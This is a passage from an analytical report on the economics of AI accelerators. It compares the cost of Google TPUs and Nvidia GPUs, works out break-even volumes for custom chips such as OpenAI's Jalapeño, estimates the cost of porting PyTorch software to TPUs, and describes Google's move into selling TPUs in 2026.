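| Five years of service | 1.22 | 2.02 | 40% |
| Three years of service | 1.60 | 2.93 | 45% |
| Seven years of service | 1.06 | 1.63 | 35% |
| Five years, electricity at twice the price | 1.34 | 2.14 | 37% |
| Five years, A idle half the time | 2.44 per busy hour | 2.02 | −21% |

A short service life is worst for owners of the more expensive chip, because they have more money to recover in the same time. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years. If rapid progress makes chips obsolete sooner, the case for the cheaper one is stronger. Customers with five-year rental contracts, which include most of Google Cloud's infrastructure customers by value, don't benefit in the same way because they have to keep paying for the old chip.

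Doubling the price of electricity adds only 12 cents an hour to the cost of running each chip. The supply of electricity can matter much more, and Patel and colleagues considered power the main limit on how fast Google could install TPUs. A company short of power needs the most work per watt, and the early Rubin systems did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200.

Idle time is the only factor in the table that reverses the result. *Using the Whole Slice* gives a real example with a group of eight TPU v5e chips, which costs $9.60 an hour however many are working. A thousand short protein queries cost $0.14 with all eight chips in use and $0.91 with only one. If a chip rented on its own ran at the same speed, the same queries would cost $0.11.

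Chip A keeps its advantage as long as it is busy for at least 60% as many hours as chip B. A GPU's versatility therefore has financial value, because its owner can use it for a simulation or another customer's program when there is no neural network to run. Google can fill its TPUs with work from its own services, but it still has to limit how many kinds of chip it offers. In 2023, Patel and colleagues argued that every additional version leaves fewer chips of each kind, which makes it harder to keep them all busy. Google had one configuration of the fourth-generation TPU at the time, but it has since split the eighth generation into separate chips for training and inference.

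## When does designing one's own chip pay?

Designing a chip pays when the total savings across all the copies a company uses exceed the one-time design cost. A data-centre accelerator breaks even at tens of thousands of chips under plausible assumptions, and at more than a hundred thousand under less favourable ones. Google and OpenAI can use that many for their own services, but few other companies can.

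### The break-even number

Design cost covers engineers' salaries, design software, licences for ready-made circuit blocks, and masks, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print circuits onto silicon. A company pays it once, whether it makes a hundred chips or a million. Each copy then has a unit cost for manufacturing, memory and packaging, plus the margin of any partner such as Broadcom. The project breaks even at this number of chips:

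**break-even number = design cost ÷ (price of the GPUs that one chip replaces − unit cost of the chip)**

Suppose the design costs $500 million and a GPU costs $30,000. The company's own chip costs $10,000 to make and does 80% of the GPU's work, so each chip replaces $24,000 worth of GPUs and saves $14,000. The company recovers the design cost after about 36,000 chips ($500 million divided by $14,000). The next table shows how this number changes when one input is varied at a time.

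| Change | Saving per chip | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14,000 | 36,000 |
| Design costs $250 million | $14,000 | 18,000 |
| Design costs $1 billion | $14,000 | 71,000 |
| GPU costs $40,000 | $22,000 | 23,000 |
| GPU costs $20,000 | $6,000 | 83,000 |
| Chip costs $5,000 to make | $19,000 | 26,000 |
| Chip costs $20,000 to make | $4,000 | 125,000 |
| Chip does all of the GPU's work | $20,000 | 25,000 |
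| Chip does half of the GPU's work | $5,000 | 100,000 |

Doubling the design cost only doubles the break-even number, but a change in any of the other inputs can eliminate the saving. If the GPU's price fell to $12,500, the chip would never pay for itself, however many the company made. At a gross margin of 75%, a $30,000 GPU costs $7,500 to make, so Nvidia could charge $12,500 and still keep a margin of 40%. A company that designs its own chip therefore depends partly on Nvidia's prices staying high.

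The formula also ignores running costs. If power, cooling and space cost $25,000 over the life of either device, the GPU costs $55,000 in total and the chip $35,000. The chip then replaces $44,000 of spending and saves only $9,000, which raises the break-even number to 56,000. The saving shrinks because a slower chip needs more racks for the same work. A chip that used much less power would recover some of the saving.

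### What a design costs

Published estimates of design cost are far below $500 million, but they are for older processes and simpler chips. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) modelled a deep-learning chip using prices from late 2016. The last column of the table gives the total cost of ownership of enough servers to perform a trillion operations a second.

| Process | Masks | Whole design | Cost per trillion operations/s |
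|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | $3.3 million | $100 |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $4.3 million | $44 |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $8.6 million | $18 |

A newer manufacturing process makes a chip more expensive to design but computation cheaper, so the best choice depends on how much computation the company needs. Khazraee and colleagues calculate that a 40-nanometre process is cheapest if the same work on GPUs would cost between $3 million and $326 million, 28 nanometres is cheapest up to about $2.9 billion, and 16 nanometres is cheapest above that. Consistent with this, Google used a 28-nanometre process for its first TPU, although the Intel processors in the same data centres were already at 22.

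These design costs are close to a minimum. The modelled chip consists of two to eight copies of a block from a published research design. The budget includes 30 person-months for designing and testing the circuits and six person-months for cloud software (about $95,000 at the study's rate for circuit designers).

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, use a fixed cost of about $30 million for a specialised chip. They later give a figure of about $80 million for the leading edge of 2018. In the example above, the break-even number would be about 600 chips at a design cost of $8.6 million and 5,700 at $80 million.

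OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, uses TSMC's much newer 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. OpenAI didn't give the design cost in its announcement. The older estimates differ by almost a factor of ten, partly because they describe different chips and processes. The $500 million in the example could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

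### Software, delay and failure

The largest omission from the original example may be software. An accelerator needs a compiler and fast routines for each new kind of model, and the company has to maintain them for as long as it uses the chip. The next table adds this cost and three other risks to the example, one at a time. All the assumptions are invented.

| Addition | Assumption | Break-even number |
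|---|---|---|
| Compiler staff | 300 engineers at $400,000 a year for five years | 79,000 |
| Delay | The chip arrives late and faces a GPU that does 1.5 times the work at the same price | 83,000 |
| Failure | Half of such projects fail before mass production | 71,000 |
| Changing models | New models make the chip useless after three years, while a GPU lasts five | 114,000 |

The compiler team in this example costs $600 million, more than the design itself. Delay matters because the chip must compete with the GPUs on sale when it arrives. The risks also compound, and with both the compiler team and the delay, the break-even number is about 183,000.

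If a design fails, the team can reuse some of its circuits and software in the next version. But a company that expects to need two attempts should budget for both.

### The two-for-two rule

Magaki and colleagues proposed a simpler test in 2016, which Khazraee and colleagues call the two-for-two rule. A custom chip at least breaks even if running the work on existing hardware costs more than twice as much as designing the chip, and the chip at least halves the cost per unit of computation. In their example, YouTube spends $30 million a year converting videos, and a custom chip costs $10 million to design. If the chip halves the running cost to $15 million, the first year costs $25 million including the design, a saving of $5 million.

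The two conditions can be combined. If the chip makes each unit of computation cheaper by a factor of k, it breaks even when:

**existing cost ÷ design cost = k ÷ (k − 1)**

A twofold improvement pays off if the company's existing spending is at least twice the design cost, and a tenfold improvement needs only 1.1 times. A 25% saving (k = 1.33) needs four times. Even a tiny saving can be enough for the largest companies. A panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Bespoke Silicon Redefines Custom ASICs* says that 1% of Google's costs is hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to pay for many chip teams.

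Khazraee and colleagues thought most accelerators would easily halve the cost of computation, which left design cost as the main obstacle. Their 28-nanometre chip cost about 1/400 as much per operation as Nvidia's K20X. But their figure for the K20X was only 0.26 trillion operations a second, about 7% of the peak Dally gives, and the K20X had no tensor cores.

Halving the cost of current GPUs is hard. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's cost per operation is 50% to 62% lower on Ironwood than on a GB300, so even the most experienced designer of such chips only just meets the condition, and part of its saving comes from not paying Nvidia's margin. The researchers behind the rule later advised aiming for an eightfold improvement, far more than any of the estimates for Ironwood. The first factor of two provides the saving, the second allows for a design that falls short, and the third allows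 for better GPUs by the time the chip arrives.

### Racing against a chip that keeps improving

Thompson and Spanuth build the improvement of general chips into their model, which compares a specialised chip with a series of ever-faster general ones that cost the same in total. The specialised chip is the better choice if its initial speedup is at least:

**((1 + λ)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + λ))**

Here λ is the yearly improvement in general chips' performance per dollar, and T is the number of years over which the two options cost the same. Under the model's assumptions, either kind of chip costs $50 to manufacture, fixed costs add another $50 to a general chip, and users replace general chips every four years. If the specialised chip has fixed costs of $30 million, T is 2 × (1 + $30 million ÷ ($50 × number of chips)).

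General chips improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. The table gives the break-even number at each rate. Its last column applies the simple formula from the start of this section to the same costs.

| Speedup from specialising | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
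| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 | 200,000 |

When general-purpose chips improved quickly, anyone who needed more speed could wait for faster ones. As that improvement slowed, the number of custom chips needed to break even fell by 82% to 92%, which helps explain why custom chips became attractive in the 2010s.

The exact thresholds are less reliable. With 27,000 chips, the specialised chip costs almost 12 times as much as a general one, and T comes to 46 years, which is longer than anyone keeps a processor. A data centre can also buy more general chips at once instead of waiting for later ones, so the simple formula describes its choice better. The model's $50 chips are also PC processors, whereas accelerators cost thousands of dollars.

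The cost of rewriting software raises the thresholds. At the paper's rate of $11 a line, a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, and one the size of Microsoft Office adds about $500 million. This expense also makes those who have switched to a specialised chip less likely to switch back.

### Users left in the slow lane

Thompson and Spanuth warn that specialisation can hurt people who keep using general chips. Sales of these chips fund the next generation. If the largest customers leave, manufacturers have less money for improvements, progress slows, and more customers have a reason to switch. They predict a "fast lane" for applications with enough demand to justify their own chips and a "slow lane" for the rest. Over ten years, an improvement of 48% a year multiplies performance per dollar by about 50, while 8% a year only about doubles it.

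People are most likely to be left behind if their programs gain little from specialised hardware, or if they need too few chips to cover the cost of designing one. A research group with an unusual simulation may have both problems. Many small users might together need enough chips, but they would struggle to organise a joint order. A cloud company can solve this by paying for the design and renting out the chips.

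The warning is about CPUs, and Thompson and Spanuth count GPUs among the specialised chips, so it applies less neatly to a contest between GPUs and TPUs. Nvidia has plenty of money for new chips, but it designs them around the needs of its largest customers. Rubin did not improve on the H100's ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, so scientists who rely on it can be left with slow progress even when the chip they use is selling extremely well.

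### Companies with their own workload

Google is the clearest success. It designed its first TPU for work it already had to do, and had the chip in service 15 months after the project started. Its deal with Anthropic alone covers a million Ironwood TPUs, about 28 times the break-even number in the original example. Google could also spread its software costs over many generations of chips, which a company designing its first chip can't do.

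Amazon had the necessary volume early on. In *Tensor Processing Unit*, a blog post about Google's first chip, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division writes that the division was deploying "many hundreds of thousands" of custom chips a year. That figure covers all custom chips, not just those for neural networks. Amazon's training accelerator, Trainium, also has a large outside user, Anthropic, so its volume doesn't depend only on Amazon's own models.

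Microsoft and Meta have large workloads of their own but still buy other chips. Microsoft introduced its Maia accelerator in 2023 and a successor, Maia 200, in January 2026. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of OpenAI's chips. This could mean that Maia falls short, or simply that Microsoft needs every accelerator it can get.

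Meta designed its MTIA chips mainly for the recommendation models that choose which posts and advertisements to show, which are a huge and steady workload. It had dropped an earlier inference chip in 2022 and bought Nvidia GPUs instead. Both projects had certain demand, so demand alone can't explain why only one survived.

The newest test is OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. According to OpenAI (2026), it took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the first engineers. Design work began in mid-2024, and OpenAI planned its first deployment for the end of 2026. Getting the chip into service would therefore take about two and a half years, even on what OpenAI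 believes is a record schedule.

OpenAI also says that its own AI models sped up parts of the work. If such tools halved the design cost in the original example, the break-even number would halve to 18,000.

First-generation chips are usually uncompetitive, but Shan and colleagues found that in early tests Jalapeño did more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell in almost every setting they saw. It produced more than 700 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1 when serving a single user. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers, and they had no results for long sessions with AI agents.

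They also think Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin rather than Blackwell. Jalapeño uses the same generation of high-bandwidth memory as Rubin, which was starting to reach customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Rubin also does far more work per megawatt than Blackwell. Jalapeño may well outperform the GPU that was on sale when its design began but be much more closely matched with the one on sale when it enters service.

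OpenAI plans to deploy Jalapeño at gigawatt scale, so volume should not be a problem. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a gigawatt would power about 670,000 of them, almost 19 times the example's break-even number. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that only a limited number of systems would be ready in 2026, with more in 2027 and a second generation already well into development. The chip isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia.

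OpenAI has also hedged against changes in its models. Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño as a general inference chip that runs several companies' models, and OpenAI's engineers showed them the video game Doom running on it. That flexibility could also help if OpenAI decides to sell the chip. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the company is leaving that option open but expects to be busy meeting its own needs for a long time.

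Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into a chip of its own, Axios reports. Its break-even number could be unusually high, because it can already get TPUs and Trainium chips. The price in the formula should be that of the best alternative, which for Anthropic may not be a GPU. If a TPU that did all of the example GPU's work cost $15,000, each custom chip would save only $2,000, and Anthropic would need 250,000 of them to break even. It might still go ahead to secure supply or to get better terms from Google and Amazon.

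### Start-ups without one

Start-ups have to cover the same design and software costs without knowing whether anyone will buy the chip. By 2017, at least 12 companies had been founded to make AI chips, according to a count cited by Thompson and Spanuth. Several prominent start-ups of that period did not last as independent chipmakers. Wave Computing filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and SoftBank bought the British company Graphcore in 2024. Intel bought Nervana in 2016 and worked with Facebook on the Lake Crest processor, but in 2020 it abandoned Nervana's chips in favour of those from Habana, another start-up it had bought.

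A sale is not always a failure. Groq's design was valuable enough for Nvidia to sell its own version, and Nvidia's existing customers gave the design a much larger market.

A guaranteed workload seems to help a great deal. It makes the volume predictable, and the company's own engineers can tune a few important models instead of supporting whatever a customer brings. It also lets a company keep going after a weak first chip, as Meta did. But the companies with the largest workloads are also among the richest and can hire the best engineers, so we can't tell from these cases how much of their success comes from the workload itself.

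Nvidia is the main counterexample, since it built its business by selling to others. It had a different advantage over the start-ups, because people were already buying its GPUs to play video games before neural networks became a large market.

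## What does it cost to move software from GPUs to TPUs?

Since October 2026, many programs written for Nvidia's GPUs have been able to run on a TPU after a change of a few words. Making them run fast is harder, and can take weeks of tuning or even new hand-written routines for the slowest steps. A laboratory with thousands of chips can often recover the cost of this work within months, but one with a hundred may never recover it.

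### From program to chip

Most researchers write neural networks in a framework, a library that supplies common operations. The most widely used is PyTorch, which Meta created. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch relies on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, which includes large libraries of ready-made kernels for common operations.

A layer might multiply two matrices and then apply ReLU. When the program reaches the multiplication, PyTorch picks a suitable CUDA kernel and the GPU runs it. PyTorch then does the same for ReLU. Programmers like this approach, called eager execution, because they can stop after any line and inspect the numbers. If no existing kernel suits them, they can write their own.

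A TPU has no caches, so software has to plan every transfer between HBM and on-chip memory. XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks, does this planning. Developers usually use XLA through JAX, which goes through their program once without real data and records each operation and the sizes of its matrices. XLA then merges operations where it can, pads the matrices to fit the array, schedules the transfers and produces one program that the TPU can run repeatedly.

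Merging operations, or fusing them, reduces memory traffic. The earlier example layer, with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a batch of 512, moves 13.6 megabytes, including 4.2 megabytes of output. A separate ReLU step would read that output and write it back, adding 8.4 megabytes, or 62%. With fusion, the chip applies ReLU before the output leaves on-chip memory. CUDA libraries also contain fused kernels, and PyTorch has an optional compiler for GPUs, but XLA searches the whole program for operations to fuse by default.

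XLA works best when every step is the same, as in most training, because it compiles the program once and the chip then runs it for weeks. When a matrix has a new size, XLA has to compile again. According to PyTorch's guide to its older TPU software, a training step that has to recompile can be ten or more times slower.

Inference is less regular, because prompts differ in length and the number of users keeps changing. Engineers usually compile the model for a few fixed sizes and pad other inputs to fit. Ibarra and colleagues describe a case in which the software sized some of its bookkeeping for the largest number of requests it might receive. Sizing it for the actual number raised Ironwood's throughput by 8% with 64 requests in progress. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's work on letting one compiled program handle a range of sizes.

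### Running PyTorch on a TPU

Google first connected PyTorch to XLA in 2020, with software called PyTorch/XLA. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists its faults: programmers had to mark which parts to compile, compiling was slow, and it had no eager execution. It also needed every process to run the same code, whereas PyTorch programs often give one process extra work such as logging. Research teams at Meta used PyTorch/XLA heavily, but Patel and colleagues report that it never spread through the company and that Meta cancelled its TPU contracts in 2023.

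Its replacement, TorchTPU, began in mid-2025 as a joint project with Meta's PyTorch team, and Google published the code on 20 October 2026. Patel and colleagues say Google built it mainly for Meta, which wanted TPUs but did not want to move to JAX. PyTorch now treats a TPU as an ordinary device, so a programmer can replace "cuda" with "tpu" and run the same model. TorchTPU also supports eager execution, including a mode that automatically groups operations as they arrive. Basile and colleagues found this mode 50% to more than 100% faster than running operations one at a time. Models run fastest when PyTorch records the whole program and passes it to XLA.

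The TorchTPU team checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran without further changes. This is good evidence that common models now work on TPUs, but it doesn't show how fast they run. Popular models use mostly standard operations. Unusual research code is more likely to need an operation that TorchTPU lacked at its release, when it supported about 450 of PyTorch's operations.

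Google's best published training result is 52% utilisation on Qwen3-8B, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That is well above the 30% rule of thumb for Nvidia's GPUs, but it is a best case on a small model.

A laboratory could also rewrite its code in JAX, which takes more work at the start but has advantages for very large training runs. The PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang (2025) considered JAX "years ahead" in using a compiler to divide a model among many chips.

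Most users of open models run inference with vLLM or SGLang, two open-source engines that batch requests and manage the KV cache. SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to LMSYS (2026). Both engines previously used JAX to run on TPUs. vLLM translated PyTorch models into JAX, and SGLang had a separate JAX version. In their announcement, vLLM's developers promised that PyTorch models would run without code changes, but Patel and colleagues doubted this in 2025 because the engine supported so few models on TPUs.

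The new versions use TorchTPU, so their developers can share far more code between GPUs and TPUs. The vLLM version is open source. Meta serves models in production with the SGLang version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark, because Meta gave up on TPUs three years earlier and now relies on them for live traffic. But Meta helped to write the software, so its experience may not be typical.

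### Making it run fast

Simpson acknowledges that changing one word does not give peak speed, because a model's matrices and operations may suit a GPU better than a TPU. Some custom kernels must be redesigned rather than translated. For mixture-of-experts models, for example, vLLM's existing kernel sorted tokens by expert, and sorting is slow on TPUs. Google's engineers wrote a new kernel that avoids the sort and handles one expert at a time on each device. Patel and colleagues report that it ran three to four times as fast.

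The effort varies widely between models. Tuning Qwen3.5, the first model on the new software, took hundreds of engineering hours. Ibarra and colleagues expect weeks of work for a model whose matrices fit the TPU's array, while a model that fits badly needs new kernels just to match a GPU. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss fits badly because its attention heads are 64 numbers wide. Its developers fixed that width before training, so a company that only serves the model cannot change it.

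Sail Research's *Chasing Speed of Light on TPU v6e* is the most detailed public account of tuning. The company ran Gemma 4 on four Trillium chips and measured how fast they processed 8,192-token prompts.

| Setup | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| Trillium, SGLang's JAX version as supplied | 32% |
| Trillium, after replacing the main communication steps | about 52% |
| Trillium, after further tuning | 63% |
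| H100, SGLang's default settings | 38% |
| H100, with a different attention kernel selected | 56% |

Sail Research's changes doubled throughput from 18,228 to 36,669 tokens a second, which halved the cost of each prompt token. Much of the gain came from letting chips exchange data while they multiplied matrices. The XLA compiler can overlap these steps automatically, but it saved only about 0.45 of a possible 1.3 milliseconds per layer, so the engineers wrote their own kernels in Pallas, Google's language for programming TPUs directly.

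The H100 rows show the benefit of CUDA's larger stock of software. Choosing another ready-made kernel raised the GPU's utilisation by 18 percentage points, while most of the TPU's improvement required custom code, although its final result was slightly better. The test covers only prompt processing, which suits Trillium because it needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth.

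Engineers also have to check that the new version gives the same answers. Small differences are normal, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so engineers have to decide which differences are harmless. Too much caution can make the software slower. SGLang's developers had chosen small blocks for the attention kernel on TPUs to match the precision of an older version. Sail Research found that blocks 16 times as large gave the same error to four significant figures and made the kernel almost six times as fast.

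Staff also need time to learn the new tools. Sail Research thought the work required no deep prior knowledge of TPUs, but its engineers lost time to faults that produced no warning. Their program once listed the four chips in an order that assumed diagonal links, which the hardware doesn't have, so it gave correct results but ran at about half the speed. They also had to experiment with poorly documented compiler settings. Google's engineers have better internal tools, according to Patel and colleagues, and far fewer outside developers know TPUs than CUDA, so there are fewer people to ask.

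### Who can recover the cost?

Most of this work costs the same whether the program then runs on ten chips or ten thousand. It can therefore be treated like the design cost of a chip:

**years to recover the cost = porting cost ÷ (yearly GPU bill × share saved − yearly upkeep)**

Suppose a laboratory assigns 20 engineers to the move for a year, at $400,000 each, and then keeps five of them to port new models. The move costs $8 million, and the later porting costs $2 million a year. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.71 an hour, a GB300 costs about $23,700 a year. The table uses two of the savings given earlier, 37% (the estimate for Anthropic at equal utilisation) and 12% (from the study of Gemma 4 at Google's on-demand prices).

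| GPUs replaced | Yearly GPU bill | Time to recover at 37% saving | Time to recover at 12% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.4 million | Never | Never |
| 1,000 | $24 million | 14 months | 9 years |
| 10,000 | $237 million | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| 100,000 | $2.4 billion | 3 days | 10 days |

These times start when the TPUs enter service, so the year of preparation must be added. Even so, the porting cost hardly matters to a company the size of Anthropic, which also employs former Google compiler engineers. 刘 (2026) reports in *谷歌加速挑战英伟达* that OpenAI has begun advertising for TPU compiler engineers.

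A small laboratory that runs one model on 100 GPUs might need one full-time engineer for the TPU version, rather than 20. It would then gain about $480,000 a year if TPUs cut its computing costs by 37%, but lose about $115,000 a year if they cut them by only 12%. The loss is more likely, because small customers rarely get Anthropic's prices.

If shared software such as vLLM or SGLang already runs a model well on TPUs, a small customer pays almost none of the porting cost. Tuning can also pay for itself on a small fleet when the original software is slow. At the list price of $2.70 per chip-hour, doubling the output of 17 Trillium chips is worth about $400,000 a year, enough to employ one engineer.

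### What Google keeps closed

In November 2025 Patel and colleagues named three important parts of the TPU software that Google had not made open source: the XLA compiler for TPUs, the runtime that runs compiled programs, and MegaScale, which trains models across several pods. They argued that this left users unable to find out why their code failed or ran slowly.

Google has since opened other parts of its TPU software. TorchTPU connects PyTorch to XLA, and InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs* (2026) describes a library that moves data between TPUs, host memory and storage. But TorchTPU still depends on XLA to produce the final TPU program. The parts that remain closed made it hard for Sail Research to find out why some of its kernels stalled. The kernels were too large for the chip's instruction memory. Google doesn't document the size of that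 memory, so the engineers had to rely on an outsider's reverse engineering, which put it at about 4 megabytes.

Nvidia keeps important software closed too. Open-source developers told Shan and colleagues that one driver feature PyTorch needed had spent three months in Nvidia's legal review. But CUDA has many more users, who have already found and described many of its problems.

### Will CUDA's lead last?

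The argument that Nvidia's lead will last depends on researchers' habits as much as on existing code. Researchers develop models on GPUs, so they choose sizes that GPUs handle well, such as attention heads with a width of 64. New open models then run best on Nvidia's chips from the day of release, which gives the next group of researchers a reason to use GPUs. vLLM and SGLang still concentrate their release-day support on Nvidia. HardverFokusz.hu's *A Meta a Google AI-chipjeit használja a PyTorch-hoz* (2026) gives 2027 as the target for supporting new open models on TPUs as soon as they are released.

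Most people who use PyTorch or vLLM never write CUDA code, so they can change chips once someone else has ported the software. Amazon opened a public test of TorchNeuron, its PyTorch software for Trainium, at the same time as Google released TorchTPU, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Ironwood came close to Nvidia's chips on Muse Spark Open, even though Meta designed that model for GPUs. Staying with Nvidia also takes work, since engineers had to rewrite Hopper's matrix routines for Blackwell.

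AI-written code should reduce the porting cost further. AI agents are well suited to porting kernels because they can check the new version's output against the original's and time it to see whether it is faster. If agents cut both the porting cost and the upkeep in the example by three-quarters, a laboratory with 250 GPUs would recover its money as quickly as one with 1,000 does now.

Nvidia can use agents too. Shan and colleagues report that large groups of agents worked with its engineers on its response to Ironwood's Qwen3.5 result, so agents may help Nvidia keep a lead in speed. But a large library of finished kernels is less of a barrier to competitors when they can produce their own cheaply. The lead already looks weak for large companies that run standard language models. It is likely to last longer for unusual research code, and for models whose dimensions fit a TPU badly, because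 new software can't fully make up for a poor fit.

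## Who can buy TPUs, and on what terms?

Any company can apply to rent TPUs in Google's cloud, but Google sells them only to a small group of large customers, such as AI laboratories and trading firms. These buyers get complete systems with Google's own network and software. Google announced the sales in April 2026, delivered the first systems by the end of June, and expects most of the revenue from the first contracts to come in 2027.

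### Renting, hosting and buying

Google has rented out TPUs since 2018. It owns the chips, runs them in its own data centres and replaces the ones that fail. More recently it has also placed TPUs with outside operators, who provide the building and the electricity. In an outright sale, the customer owns the chips and bears the risk that they will go out of date.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Where they run | Examples |
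|---|---|---|---|
| Rental from Google Cloud | Google | Google's data centres | Thinking Machines Lab, Boston Dynamics |
| Hosting by another operator | Varies, often undisclosed | The operator's data centres | Fluidstack (for Anthropic), the Blackstone venture, Oracle |
| Outright sale | The customer | The customer's data centres, or a host's | Part of Anthropic's order, buyers Google has not named |

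In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them through Broadcom and rent the other 600,000 from Google.

### Why Google only rented them for so long

Google was short of TPUs itself, so each one it sold left fewer for its own researchers, products and cloud customers. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. He also said that Google allocates computing power first to its own AI researchers, because every other product depends on their models, and then plans for Search, YouTube and its cloud customers.

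Google also protected its advantage over other cloud companies by renting out TPUs rather than selling them. Amazon and Microsoft could not offer them, so anyone who wanted to use a TPU had to become a Google Cloud customer.

Outside buyers would also have needed a lot of help. Google built its TPUs around its own data centres, optical switches and software tools, and did not release good PyTorch support until October 2026. Google's executives have talked openly about the shortage, but the other two explanations are inferences from how the company designed and used the chips.

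### How Google started selling

Google first tried to place TPUs with "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The Information reports that Google held talks with several in 2025, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, and that the talks largely failed. Google instead made a deal with Fluidstack, a start-up new to the business, to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic, and guaranteed billions of dollars of leases and debt to make this possible.

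Those guarantees are an important part of the terms because lenders take a bigger risk on a data centre full of TPUs than on one full of GPUs. A company that rents out GPUs and loses its main customer can look for another among the many that use Nvidia's chips, while a TPU data centre has far fewer possible tenants. Google removed some of that risk by promising to pay if others could not.

Pichai announced on 29 April 2026 that Google would sell TPUs directly, delivering them to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". He named AI laboratories, financial trading firms and high-performance computing as sources of demand.

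A month later, Blackstone, an investment company and the world's largest provider of data centres, announced a joint venture with Google. According to StorageNewsletter's *Blackstone Announces Joint Venture with Google to Create New TPU Cloud* (2026), Blackstone's funds will initially invest $5 billion, and Google will supply the TPUs, software and services. The venture plans to have 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, that would power about 330,000 TPUs, a third of the number in Anthropic's deal. Bisnow's *Blackstone Bets $5B On AI Cloud Venture With Google* adds that Blackstone will own the majority and that, with borrowing, the venture is likely to spend about $25 billion on computing power. Google can therefore supply many TPUs without paying for all the buildings that house them.

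The first systems reached customers' data centres between April and June. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, did not name the buyers or describe the terms (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Google still kept most of its TPUs to use itself or rent out.

Meta gave up on TPUs in 2023 but is now one of the few large users known to run them in its own data centres.

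For a long time, OpenAI's interest in TPUs was reported but unconfirmed. OpenAI confirmed it in October 2026 by announcing a plan to buy the chips, though the plan could still change before delivery.

On 27 October, Oracle (2026) announced that it would offer TPUs through its cloud. Deutscher (2026), in *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*, describes this as the first time Google has supplied the chips to another hyperscaler, one of the companies that run the largest clouds. Oracle will start installing them in 2027. The two companies have not disclosed the capacity, the price or which TPUs Oracle will get, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

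### What the accounts show

Alphabet includes TPU sales in Google Cloud's revenue. The next table covers the first three quarters of 2026. The backlog is the value of signed contracts that Google has not yet recorded as revenue.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Backlog | TPU system sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $20.0 billion | 63% | $462 billion | Contracts signed, no deliveries |
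| April–June | $24.8 billion | 82% | $514 billion | First deliveries |
| July–September | $30.7 billion | 103% | $561 billion | "A meaningful contributor" to growth |

The description in the last row comes from Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, quoted in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Kurian also said that cloud revenue had grown very strongly even without TPU systems, and that Google's ordinary cloud platform brought in the vast majority of it. Most of the backlog also consists of ordinary cloud contracts, so it is a poor guide to TPU sales.

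In September, Kurian claimed that Google's chip-selling business was twice as large as that of a rival cloud company, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Without a dollar figure, the comparison gives little idea of the business's size. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* attributes part of the 82% growth in the second quarter to the first sales, but Ashkenazi expected only a relatively small portion of the contracts' revenue in 2026. She had also warned in April that this revenue would vary from quarter to quarter, depending on when systems shipped.

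Selling hardware also ties up cash, because Google pays for components long before customers pay for finished systems. In the third quarter, Alphabet invested $51.4 billion, $9.1 billion more than the $42.3 billion its operations brought in. 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026) lists a growing stock of TPUs as one cause of the shortfall, along with a $5.2 billion European fine. Kurian told investors that signed contracts covered the entire stock, so the main risk is late delivery or a customer that can't pay.

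### What a buyer gets, and for how much

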